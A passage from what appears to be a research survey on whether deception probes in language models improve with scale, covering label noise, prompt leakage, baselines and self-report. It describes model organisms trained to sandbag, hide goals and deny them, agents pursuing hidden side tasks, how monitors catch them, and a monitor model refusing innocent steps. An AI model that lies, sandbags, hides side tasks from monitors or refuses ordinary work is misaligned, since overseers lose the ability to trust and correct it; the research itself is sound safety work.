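| Concept emergence | A state that marks departures from the model's own belief | The rise persists when lies and honest statements share the same text, and on new kinds of lie |
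| Surface correlates | Encoding of topic, tone, length or vagueness | A classifier that sees only the text shows a similar rise; the probe's rise shrinks when lies and honest answers are matched on these features |
| Leaked instructions | Traces of the prompt's instruction to lie | The probe scores high before the response begins, and when the model disobeys and tells the truth |
| Cleaner obedience | How reliably the model lies when told to | Keeping only confirmed lies raises the small models' scores and flattens the curve |
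| Wider factual knowledge | The share of the test facts that the model knows | The curve flattens on facts that every model knows |
| Output confidence | The model's certainty when it answers honestly | The model's output probabilities separate the classes about as well; the probe flags honest guesses as lies |
| Unequal measurement | The number of layers to choose from, the length of the activation vector, the fit of the threshold | The curve flattens when all models get the same treatment |

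Several of these can be true at once, and there is already some evidence on most of them.

In safety data, surface features of the text often correlate with the label. Wu and Wei found public datasets on which a probe was near its maximum accuracy after 32 training examples. They report that in many of these datasets, the words alone are enough to predict the label. They then built their own datasets from pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. Probe error still fell with model size, so surface wording probably doesn't explain the whole trend, at least for factual truth.

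The two explanations that involve instructions are hard to reconcile. Suppose the labels come from the prompt, so that every response to "lie to the user" counts as a lie. A probe that detects the instruction will then be marked correct even when the model disobeys. Poor obedience can lower a small model's score only if the probe depends on the response. So if removing failed lies flattens the curve, the probe was not relying on the instruction alone.

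Larger models' wider knowledge is the rival explanation hardest to separate from emergence, because a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models say what they believe, found that larger models' stated beliefs pass consistency checks more often. Keeping only questions that a model answers correctly, as Cooney and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a small model may get a question right once without having a stable belief about it.

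There is less direct evidence about output confidence, but output probabilities do carry a lot of signal. Cooney and colleagues trained a classifier on models' yes-or-no probabilities for unrelated questions. On prompted lies, it had a median AUROC of 0.93, against 0.91 for their facts probe, across the models that they later fine-tuned to lie. These probabilities aren't the model's confidence in its original answer, so the result doesn't show whether the probe picks up confidence.

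*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) checked one form of unequal measurement. In its preliminary runs, deeper models had more layers from which to pick the best score. The final version probes 12 layers in every model and chooses among them on held-out data. Picking the best layer after the fact would have inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019 on average, with no consistent increase in deeper models. This is too little to explain a rise from 0.70 to 0.95, although the inflation could be larger in deception studies with small test sets.

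### A concept that appears or one that becomes easier to read

Suppose all the rival explanations fail for some curve. If the small models lack the state entirely, probe accuracy should stay near chance on a well-controlled test, even with more training examples, other layers or stronger probes. If they have the state in a less accessible form, at least one of these changes should raise it.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed for an association that the model must track within its prompt, and found a pattern that looks like a concept appearing. In the Pythia family, probe accuracy ended near chance for models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for models with a billion or more. But the probe used a fixed middle layer, so the smaller models may have held the information in another layer.

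Wu and Wei found a smooth trend for factual truth, and their results show how easily one pattern can pass for the other. They fitted the error of the all-layer probe on Qwen 2.5, for a model with $N$ billion parameters and $D$ training examples, as

$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}.$$

The formula typically misses the measured errors by about 0.03. Converted to AUROC, it gives:

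| Training examples | 0.5B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

These base models read statements that someone else wrote, so the figures concern truth, not lying. A team with a thousand examples would find truth barely readable at the smaller size and clearly readable at the larger, and might well report that the concept had emerged between the two. The same team would find the concept in the smallest model too if it had a million examples.

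## Checking that the labels mark lies

Whether a model lied depends on what it believed when it answered, so we can't tell just by looking up whether its statement is true. Before interpreting a deception probe's scaling curve, researchers have to check that the positive examples are lies and not honest mistakes, habits or acting. If the labels are less accurate for small models than for large ones, the curve will rise even when every model represents deception equally well.

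### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Cooney and colleagues describe a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is some other colour. The training may instead have changed its belief, or taught it to answer "green" as a reflex, with no internal sense of saying something false. The output is the same in all three cases. An evaluation that labels every "green" as a lie will penalise a probe for correctly giving a low score to a sincere or automatic answer.

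Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind say in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this sort of ambiguity is the main obstacle to research on deception detectors. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This is a stricter standard than knowingly saying something false, but the problems they describe affect both.

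Some false answers labelled as lies may be reflexes. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum. Researchers can test this by varying what the user seems to know and checking whether the false answers change. The same test works for a dog that Smith and colleagues describe, which whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't tracking what the owner believes.

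Role-play is harder to rule out. In one scenario from the MASK benchmark, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, then assured the president that the documents were safe. MASK's procedure labels this a lie, although it reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such system prompts in real use. The larger, newer models judged most of them implausible, while Gemma 3 27B accepted more of them. The question itself may have made the models more likely to call the prompts implausible. Still, a small model might treat a prompt as real when a large one treats it as a writing exercise, and the label would then mean different things at different model sizes.

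A prompt can also change what the model believes. Telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its own identity after a MASK prompt, but usually failed after a plausible system prompt saying that it was Qwen, a different company's model. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have this effect, which suggests that Gemini was doing more than following instructions. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it wasn't lying when it said so.

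Labels can also miss lies. MASK checks each response against a single statement, such as whether a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. In one case the model admitted that the staff knew but then invented reassuring details, and MASK labeled the response honest.

### Contextual and introspective falsehoods

*Telling FIBS* avoids the question of intent by labelling only knowing falsehoods, and it sorts them by where the evidence for the model's belief comes from. A falsehood is contextual if the transcript establishes the fact the model contradicts, as when a tool returns an error and the assistant reports success. Any reader of the transcript can label such a falsehood, and the label holds for any competent model.

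All other knowing falsehoods are introspective, meaning that labelling them takes some knowledge of the model. One example is a model's denial that it has a hidden goal. The study uses three grounds for attributing a belief to a model: evidence in the context, how the model answers without the pressure to lie (neutral elicitation), and what its training required it to treat as true. Only the first is enough to make a falsehood contextual, because the other two depend on the model. Training requires nearly every model to treat very well-known facts as true, so the study calls falsehoods about them "pseudo-contextual".

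For neutral elicitation, the study asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept a question only if all ten answers were the same letter. A model choosing among four letters at random would pass on about one question in 260,000, compared with one in four if the test required a single correct answer. But the test measures consistency, so a model that always chose A would pass too.

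The researchers then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. The hint might persuade the model, in which case its new answer would be sincere. They partly avoided this problem by scoring the probe on a follow-up question about whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. If the model had switched answers, replying "yes" would be false whether or not the hint had convinced it.

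### Verifying a hidden belief

To check that prompted lies are lies, Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Because this filter needs a reliable answer key, they first had Claude Opus 4.6 remove trivia questions whose listed answer was wrong or not the only correct one. The filter shows that the model knew the answer under the neutral prompt, but not that it still believed that answer under the lying prompt or that it followed the instruction to lie.

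Trained lies need more work. The team built 13 model organisms of seven types on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. For each type, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour and how to deny it, then collected the model's responses under that prompt. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses, and the team fine-tuned the model on them with the system prompt removed. Two types assume the user is a man or a woman and tailor their answers accordingly, but deny knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets maths questions wrong when they are in English.

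The first check was to read the models' written reasoning and discard any response without a clear sign of the belief. In one transcript, the model wrote that the user is female and that its reply should deny knowing this. The fine-tuning data contained reasoning of the same kind, which weakens this otherwise strong evidence. The models may have learned to write such sentences without believing them.

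The team also used held-out tasks that draw on the belief without asking about it. One task was to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the form of the past participle depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on their trained belief in 60% of cases on average when built on Qwen 3.5 27B, and in 78% when built on Qwen 3.6 27B. The held-out questions for the maths organisms included a maths problem presented as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. On 94% of these held-out questions, the organisms reasoned about underperforming.

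Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't score 100%, because the tasks make the belief relevant without requiring it. The 94% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it counts what the model writes in its reasoning, which is what the fine-tuning shaped. A French participle in the visible answer is stronger evidence because it is further from the training data.

### What earlier model organisms establish

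Cooney and colleagues also surveyed seven families of existing organisms with publicly available weights, and found limited evidence of belief in most of them.

| Family | Hidden behaviour | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password | The behaviour alone |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | The same, with other trained behaviours as distractions | The behaviour alone |
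| AuditBench | One of 14 behaviours, with training against confessing | The behaviour alone |
| Taboo | Gives hints about a secret word but never says it | Hints identify a word that is absent from the training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follows an encoded instruction and denies being able to decode it | Obeys instructions whose decoded form is absent from the training data |
| Soft-Trigger | Underperforms when the prompt contains a phrase of a certain kind | Responds to phrases that are absent from the training data |
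| Gender Secret | Assumes the user's gender and denies knowing it | Answers fit that gender on held-out prompts |

The sandbagging model organisms "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", according to their creators. The Taboo, Secret Side Constraint and Soft-Trigger models may have learned a general pattern of inputs and outputs with no internal state that represents the secret. Gender Secret has the best evidence in the table, but in Cooney and colleagues' own held-out tests, the original female version still responded as if the user were male 23% of the time.

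An older argument has a similar gap. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) found that models fine-tuned to lie also gave false answers to questions outside the fine-tuning data, and concluded that the training had not overwritten their knowledge. That seems right, since reliably avoiding the correct answer to a new question requires some access to it, but a model could have that access without any internal state that marks its answer as false.

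Several of these families use Llama 3.3 70B, whose self-reports are unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of the model yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and behaviours that nobody had trained into it. It wrongly answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about hidden objectives, 3 of 11 about sandbagging, and 17.5% to 20% of those about each of four AuditBench behaviours. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective". Admissions from an organism built on this model therefore can't establish that it knows its own secret, and its denials may be sincere.

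On the sandbagging questions, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse, with 6 false confessions out of 11, while Gemma 3 27B made none. Two Llama models of different versions aren't enough to establish a trend. But if small models are generally worse at reporting on themselves, labels based on self-report will be noisier for them.

### The circularity of verifying beliefs

To show that a model is lying, a tester has to show that it believes the opposite of what it said. As Cooney and colleagues point out, that is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that some method has detected, and these may be easier than average for other methods to detect. The bias is clearest for detectors that use the same evidence as the verification. A judge that reads the model's reasoning did best on their model organisms, partly because they had used that reasoning to select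 the examples. Similarly, if one probe supplied the labels, another probe's score would mostly measure how much the two probes agree.

A disagreement about the maths organism shows how hard this circularity is to avoid. *Telling FIBS* found that its probe did much worse on this organism's denials than on the other organisms' denials, with an AUROC of 0.63. It argues that the label may be wrong, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it without prior context. This organism was also the hardest for an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model deliberately getting a maths question wrong.

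This is compatible with the 94% on held-out maths questions, because a belief that is active while the model does maths may be inactive when it talks about itself. A statement is a lie only if the belief is active in the context where the model makes it. But this argument is risky as a general practice, because if researchers attribute every low score to bad labels and every high score to a good probe, no result can count against the probe. The experiment with the added example is better evidence than the low score, because the researchers changed something that should affect the belief and then checked whether the probe's output changed.

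Smith and colleagues suggest a test that needs no labels for individual lies. Two equally able players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one gets the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector provides useful information, but that information could be about something other than lying. In the party game Werewolf, the players who lie are mostly the werewolves, so a detector of roles would help as much as a detector of lies.

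### How label noise can produce a rising curve

In prompted data, a response often gets the label "lie" because the prompt was meant to elicit one, but small models often fail to follow such prompts. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) reports that smaller models are much harder to prompt into giving incorrect answers. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) reports that when models were instructed to pick a wrong answer, accuracy generally fell further in the larger models of a family, with Gemma as an exception. Small models have also learned fewer facts, so more of their false answers are guesses.

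To calculate the effect on AUROC, let $\pi$ be the share of real lies among examples labelled "lie", $\pi'$ the share of real lies among examples labelled "honest", and $A$ the AUROC the probe would get with perfect labels. Then draw one example from each labelled group.

- With probability $\pi(1-\pi')$ both labels are right, and the example labelled "lie" scores higher with probability $A$.
- With probability $(1-\pi)\pi'$ both labels are wrong, and the example labelled "lie" scores higher with probability $1-A$.
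- Otherwise the two examples are of the same kind, and each is equally likely to score higher.

Adding these up gives

$$A_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (\pi - \pi')\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves a more general version of this relation.

Suppose that three models represent lying equally well, so that $A = 0.96$ for each. Every response to an honest prompt is honest ($\pi' = 0$). Under a lying prompt, a response is a real lie only if the model has a belief about the answer and also obeys. The remaining responses are guesses or honest answers, and the probe scores them like other honest answers. With invented rates for belief and obedience, the results are:

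| Model | Has a belief | Obeys | Real lies among "lies" ($\pi$) | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62% | 70% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Medium | 80% | 85% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Large | 99% | 99% | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The measured score rises from 0.70 to 0.95 although the representation is equally good in all three models. Keeping only confirmed lies would raise each score to 0.96.

If confirming every response is too expensive, a researcher can check a random sample and correct the score. *Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) gives the relation in the form needed:

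$$A = \frac{A_{\text{measured}} - \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}}{1-\alpha-\beta},$$

where $\alpha = 1-\pi$ and $\beta = \pi'$ are the error rates of the two labels. For the small model, $\alpha$ is 0.566 and $\beta$ is 0, which gives $(0.70 - 0.283)/0.434 \approx 0.96$. The correction assumes that a mislabelled response scores like any other response of its true kind. It would be wrong for a probe that reads the instruction instead of the response.

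Label errors are sometimes common enough to matter. In the Harm Pressure dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous-science question correctly under harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the user claims to be building a weapon. Cooney and colleagues used a model trained not to refuse requests to check the answer key for Llama 3.3 70B's responses. The checker disagreed with the key for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker may sometimes be wrong. But if all the disputed lies were actually honest answers and every honest label was right, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only $0.5 + 0.66 \times 0.5 = 0.83$.

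Contextual falsehoods can have much cleaner labels. *Telling FIBS* had Claude Fable 5 reread samples of the paper's training data and estimated that 0.74% of the labels were wrong. At that error rate, a perfect detector would lose less than 0.01 AUROC.

Label noise may also rise with model size. If larger models are more likely to treat an implausible scenario as fiction, role-play data will contain fewer real lies from them, which would lower the detector's measured accuracy at larger sizes. Whether noise rises or falls with size has to be measured for each dataset.

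### A different test set for each model

Keeping only the facts each model knows removes much of this noise, but it leaves different models with different facts. A small model's set is mostly famous facts, while a large model's also includes obscure ones. If beliefs about famous facts are easier to read from activations, the filter favors the small model and makes the curve of accuracy against model size too flat. If they are harder to read, the filter makes the curve too steep.

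The set of usable questions can differ a lot between models. After *Telling FIBS* required ten matching answers and at least one honest and one deceptive response to each question, between 197 and 601 questions remained per model. The three Nemotron models, from smallest to largest, kept 329, 601 and 408, so the number didn't consistently rise or fall with size. The most direct remedy is to score every model on the questions that remain for all of them. That common set can have at most 197 questions, and it will consist mostly of what the weakest model knows. Reporting this score next to each model's score on its own questions would show how much of the rise in accuracy with model size comes from the choice of questions.

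The same problem arises when models lie without being told to. On politically sensitive questions, the larger Qwen 3.5 models gave fewer false answers, so a probe's score on a large model depends on the questions that model still answers falsely.

### Leakage from prompts and sources

Even when every label is correct, the input may reveal the label, most often through the instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues hide the system prompt from their judge, but a probe reads activations that the model computes with the prompt in its context, and attention can carry traces of the instruction into every token of the response. Probe accuracy might then rise with model size simply because larger models keep a clearer trace.

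Breaking the link between instruction and label fixes this. In the long-context part of the FIBS dataset, most rows have a system prompt that calls for either honesty or lying, and the answer may follow or go against it. Each of the four combinations has 441 rows, so the instruction alone doesn't predict the label.

A model's written reasoning can also reveal the label. In the experiment with hints, the reasoning of the Nemotron models and Kimi K3 mentioned the hint in 98% to 100% of deceptive examples but in only 60% to 74% of honest ones. Leaving the reasoning in the context raised every probe's AUROC on these models. *Telling FIBS* therefore removes the reasoning for its main results.

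Leaks also arise when honest and deceptive texts come from different sources. If a model wrote its own honest answers but someone else wrote the lies, a probe can succeed by detecting text the model would have been unlikely to write. Larger models predict text better, so this cue could well become clearer with size. Using one writer for both doesn't always prevent the problem. In the FIBS examples about misreported tool results, the same model wrote the honest and false reports, but it wrote the false ones under an extra instruction that the transcript leaves out. The false reports are therefore less natural continuations of the visible transcript than the honest ones.

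*Telling FIBS* takes several steps against such cues. Where models generated their own lies, it added text from outside sources under both labels. About 39,000 follow-up answers are fixed phrases whose label depends only on the earlier conversation, so the wording of the answer doesn't reveal the label. The researchers also grouped the examples by length and by number of messages, then dropped examples until the share of lies in each group was close to the overall share. The remaining imbalance is that Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it wrote 47% of all the responses and most of the lies produced under hidden instructions, so a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising Gemma's style.

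## Comparing the probe with simpler detectors

Balancing a dataset removes only the cues that its makers thought of. Researchers can measure how much the remaining cues help by running simpler detectors on the same examples and at the same model sizes as the probe. If a detector with no access to the model's internal state improves as much as the probe does, the probe's rising accuracy is weak evidence that a concept emerged.

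Each baseline tests a different rival explanation:

| Baseline | What it has access to | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on words or text embeddings | The text alone | Topic, tone or length separates lies from honest answers |
| The model's embedding layer | The tokens the probe reads, before any processing | The probe recognises particular tokens |
| Randomly initialised model of the same shape | The text, mixed by untrained layers | Longer vectors help the probe even without learning |
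| Another model's activations on the same text | A different reader's processing of the text | Larger models are better readers |
| Output confidence | The probabilities the model gave its answer | The probe measures certainty |
| The model's own yes-or-no answer | How strongly the model leans towards admitting a lie | The output already carries the information |
| Language model that reads the transcript | The text and general knowledge | The lies become more obvious |

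### Words, embeddings and untrained networks

NLP researchers developed several of these comparisons while probing for grammar. Belinkov describes early studies that compared a probe with always guessing the most common label, or with a classifier on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector regardless of context. From 2018, several groups, including Conneau and colleagues and Zhang and Bowman, also trained probes on copies of the network with random weights. These probes could still decode a lot of information, so only accuracy above that baseline is evidence of what the network learned in training.

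The random-network baseline for a language model keeps the number of layers and the vector length but replaces the weights with random ones. The researcher then feeds in the same texts and fits the same kind of probe. In an untrained transformer, attention tends to spread fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token is roughly a scrambled average of the words so far. Longer vectors can preserve more of that average, so the baseline's score may rise with model size even though no model has learned anything. Researchers therefore need to run the baseline at every size.

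The embedding layer is easier to test but sometimes uninformative. In *Telling FIBS*, the linear probe reads the last token of a supplied answer, and that token is the same in every example, so a probe on its embedding would score exactly 0.5. This rules out the token itself as a cue, but the earlier words could still be one because attention carries information about them forward to the last token.

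If every model processes the same fixed texts, a word classifier gives the same score for all model sizes. Surface correlates could still explain the probe's rising accuracy, because a larger model may encode the same tone or topic in a form that a probe can detect more easily. If each model writes its own responses, the classifier gives a separate score for each model, and a rise means that the lies are becoming easier to tell from honest responses by their wording.

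Even a crude text baseline can do well. BashArena is a set of system-administration and programming tasks in which the agent sometimes also pursues a hidden side task. *Telling FIBS* searched the agents' visible text and tool calls for phrases such as "side task", "red team" and "penetration test". Depending on the side task, the search matched 125 to 423 of 628 runs by Qwen 3.5 397B and 203 to 389 by Nemotron 3 Ultra, but only 8 to 24 by Kimi K3. Across all three agents, it matched only one honest run. For Qwen and Nemotron, then, a string search would catch between a fifth and two-thirds of the side-task runs with almost no false alarms.

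The simpler probes did worst on Kimi K3, which rarely names its side task. The two kinds that read a single token had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85 on that agent, while every probe stayed above 0.80 on the other two. This fits the idea that simple probes rely partly on phrases that name the task, though Kimi K3 differs in other ways too. The two probes that read many tokens scored 0.97 to 0.99 on Kimi K3, so they don't depend on the agent naming the task.

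### Separating the writer from the reader

When each model writes its own responses, the writer and the reader both change at every point on a scaling curve. *AgentDecept* separated the two when it used GLM's activations to detect falsification by Gemini. Doing this for every pair of models would show where a rise comes from. Take two models and these invented AUROCs:

| | Probe on the small model | Probe on the large model |
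|---|---|---|
| Responses by the small model | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Responses by the large model | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The usual curve shows only the rise from 0.70 to 0.95. Of that 0.25, switching to the larger reader accounts for 0.10 and switching to the larger writer for 0.12. The remaining 0.03 appears only when the large model reads its own responses:

$$0.95 - 0.80 - 0.82 + 0.70 = 0.03.$$

If larger models have a state that marks departures from their own beliefs, and other readers can't infer those beliefs from the text, this last term should be large. The reader's 0.10 could still reflect a concept, such as a better grasp of what deceptive text looks like, but that concept would apply to anyone's lies. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the last term can't be large when the reader's AUROC is already high.

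### Controlling for output confidence

A probe may just be measuring how confident the model is in its answer. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) gives a way to control for this, using a probe for prediction error rather than deception. At each token of a Wikipedia text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and its loss is high if it gave the actual next token a low probability. Its confidence is the highest probability it gave to any token. The paper measures how well a linear probe on the activations tracks the loss when confidence is held fixed.

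The procedure converts the probe score $s$, the loss $\ell$ and the control variables $\mathbf{c}$ to ranks. The controls are confidence and the length (norm) of the activation vector. It then predicts the ranks of $s$ and $\ell$ from the ranks of the controls, and correlates what is left over:

$$\rho_{\text{partial}}(s, \ell \mid \mathbf{c}) = \text{corr}(e_s, e_\ell), \qquad e_x = R_x - \mathbf{C}\hat\beta_x, \qquad \hat\beta_x = \arg\min_{\beta} \lVert R_x - \mathbf{C}\beta \rVert^2.$$

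Here $R_x$ is the column of ranks of $x$, and $\mathbf{C}$ has a column of ones and one column of ranks for each control. The weights $\hat\beta_x$ give the best linear prediction of $R_x$ from the controls. With a single control $c$, the formula reduces to

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}.$$

For example, if the probe correlates with the loss at 0.5 and each correlates with the control at 0.6, the partial correlation is $(0.5 - 0.36)/0.64 \approx 0.22$, less than half the original correlation.

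On GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the control reduced the correlation between probe and loss from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, it removed 60.3% of the signal on average, ranging from 43.8% on GPT-2 to 75.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. How much signal remains also depends on the model's architecture and on how much data the probe gets.

Carmichael also gives results for different sets of controls, and these bear directly on scaling curves:

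| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 |
| Confidence and activation norm | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all possible tokens. The larger model is ahead without controls, but the smaller one is ahead with any of these controls. The two models come from different families, so this isn't a scaling result, but it shows that a larger model's lead over a smaller one can depend entirely on whether confidence is subtracted.

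These controls could miss a curved relation between confidence and loss. When Carmichael used a small neural network to predict the loss from confidence and norm, GPT-2's remaining correlation was 0.319, slightly higher than with the linear control. A stricter test also controls for the prediction of a small network trained on the final layer's activations, to check whether the middle layers hold anything that the final layer has lost or made harder to read. This reduced GPT-2's remaining signal by about half, from 0.288 at the best layer to 0.140.

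The 60.3% figure doesn't apply to deception probes. When chat models confidently gave false answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the same kind of probe had AUROCs of only 0.499 to 0.568. A researcher could still use the method for deception probes by replacing the loss with the lie label and using the model's confidence in its answer as the control.

However, controlling for confidence can also remove some of the signal the researcher is looking for. A lying model has many wrong answers to choose from, so lying may itself lower its confidence. A correlation that survives the control is good evidence of something beyond confidence, but one that disappears is harder to interpret.

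### Detectors that improve without activations

Cooney and colleagues found that their reasoning judge and their classifier on output probabilities both improved as the tested models became more capable, although neither has access to activations. The judge is GPT-5.5 Pro for all 31 tested models, with the same prompt and the same threshold (8 or more on a scale from 0 to 10), so its improvement must come from what the tested models write.

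Some of the correlation between capability and the judge's accuracy comes from the three older models that write no separate reasoning, on which the judge does little better than guess. But leaving them out lowers the correlation only from 0.71 to about 0.61, based on the published scores. Among the rest, more capable models may plan their lies more explicitly in their reasoning. They may also obey the lying prompts more reliably, which would make the labels more accurate for every detector. Either way, the behaviour being tested seems to change with capability, which makes detection easier on larger models.

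The same partial correlation measures how much the judge's trend and the probes' trends overlap. With the judge's accuracy on each model held fixed, the correlation between capability and probe accuracy falls from 0.52 to about 0.07 for the facts probe, and from 0.54 to about 0.37 for the Did-You-Lie probe. With only 31 models, each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.2, so the difference between the two probes could be chance. At face value, though, the facts probe improves mostly on models whose lies are also easier for an outside reader to recognise.

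That weakens the case for emergence but doesn't refute it. Models with a clearer internal representation of lying might also write more openly about it, and holding the judge's accuracy fixed would then remove part of a real effect.

The probability classifier is a logistic regression on the values of $\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$ for 50 questions unrelated to the lie. The model must answer each question without reasoning first. Because the questions are unrelated to the lie, the classifier has to rely on some general change in how the model answers. A state of lying could cause that change, but so could the instruction to lie, which is still in the context. More capable models may respond more consistently to such instructions.

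Cooney and colleagues also replaced the 50 numbers with activations at the same answer tokens. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76, and the activation version did worse on 17 of 20 models. On Qwen 3.5 122B it scored 0.62, compared with 0.89 for the probabilities. One would expect activations to do better if they held a much clearer signal of lying than the output does. But the activation classifier used only one layer, 80% of the way through each model, and had far more inputs to overfit, so its accuracy may understate how much information about lying the activations hold.

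Monitors that read transcripts can also score lower than probes for reasons other than having less information. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. But at 1% false alarms on Qwen 3.5 397B, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more side-task steps than a Kimi K3 monitor in both agent benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 was a poor baseline because it refused, or its provider blocked, about 5% of the innocent steps. The study gave these steps the highest suspicion score, so no threshold could keep false alarms to 1%. Comparisons should report refusals separately.

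### Asking the model

The simplest baseline is to ask the model whether it lied. *Telling FIBS* appends "Did you respond truthfully?" and uses the log-probability of "No" minus that of "Yes" as the score. This can detect lies even if the model almost always answers "Yes". For example, if the model gives "No" a probability of 2% after every lie and 0.5% after every honest answer, the AUROC is 1.

This baseline is closer to a probe than it looks. A language model computes its output probabilities from the final activation $h_L$ (after a last rescaling), using one vector $u$ for each possible token. In the standard design, the difference is therefore

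$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes}) = (u_{\text{No}} - u_{\text{Yes}}) \cdot h_L.$$

Self-report is a linear probe on the last layer, with weights that come from the model's own training. Because it isn't fitted to labelled lies, it can't pick up cues from a probe's training set. It can still respond to surface features of the transcript, and it is inaccurate for some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B.

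*Telling FIBS* compared self-report with its small-transformer probe on eight model organisms, each of which denies a hidden goal. The median AUROC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for self-report. At a threshold that allows 2% false alarms, the medians were also nearly equal, but results for individual organisms were not:

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
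|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Gets English maths questions wrong | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
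| Recommends one GPU provider | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

On the two gender organisms, asking the model works much better than probing it. An activation oracle reached 0.99 and 0.98 on the same denials, so the activations contain the information, but the probe didn't extract it.

Self-report also improves with model size. On the exam questions with a hint, self-report and the small-transformer probe both scored near the maximum from Qwen 9B upward, so the probe's high score on those models is no evidence that it found a signal missing from the output. The probe did better than self-report on Qwen 2B and the two smaller Nemotron models. The probes had a clearer advantage on politically sensitive questions, where every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 from Qwen 9B upward, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen models.

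### When the probe only ties

If the probe ties with self-report, reading the activations ranked lies no better overall than reading the output. The probe's score then can't support the claim that it found knowledge missing from the model's answers. Nor can it support the claim that the model has no internal state for lying, because the model may use such a state to compute its answer to the follow-up question. A tie with a word classifier weakens the case for emergence more, because that classifier sees only words and has no access to the model's beliefs. The test therefore gives no reason to think the probe uses those beliefs either.

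Two detectors with equal scores can flag different responses, as the gender organisms show. A count of the lies that only the probe catches needs to be compared with the count for a random ranking, because any two detectors that flag a fixed share of tokens will disagree on some of them. When Carmichael let a probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens on GPT-2, the errors that only the probe caught made up 14.9% of all errors. With a random ranking in place of the probe, the figure would have been 13.0%. A better check is to fit one classifier to both scores and test on held-out examples whether it beats either score alone.

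For a scaling curve, the useful quantity is the gap between the probe and its best baseline at each model size. Suppose the probe's AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.95. If self-report rises from 0.69 to 0.94, the curve gives almost no reason to look for anything that only activations can reveal. If every baseline stays near 0.70, something about the activations has changed, but it could still be vector length or the amount of training data rather than a concept. Gaps also shrink near the ceiling. A probe at 0.99 makes half as many ranking errors as a baseline at 0.98, even though the two scores look almost the same. *Telling FIBS* plots several results on a scale that is logarithmic in $1 - \text{AUROC}$, which keeps such differences visible.

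## Control tasks and the capacity of the probe

A longer activation vector gives the probe more weights, which let it memorise more. Unlike the baselines above, which change what the detector has access to, a control task keeps the activations and the probe but replaces the labels with random ones, so the probe can succeed only by memorising.

### Random labels for word types

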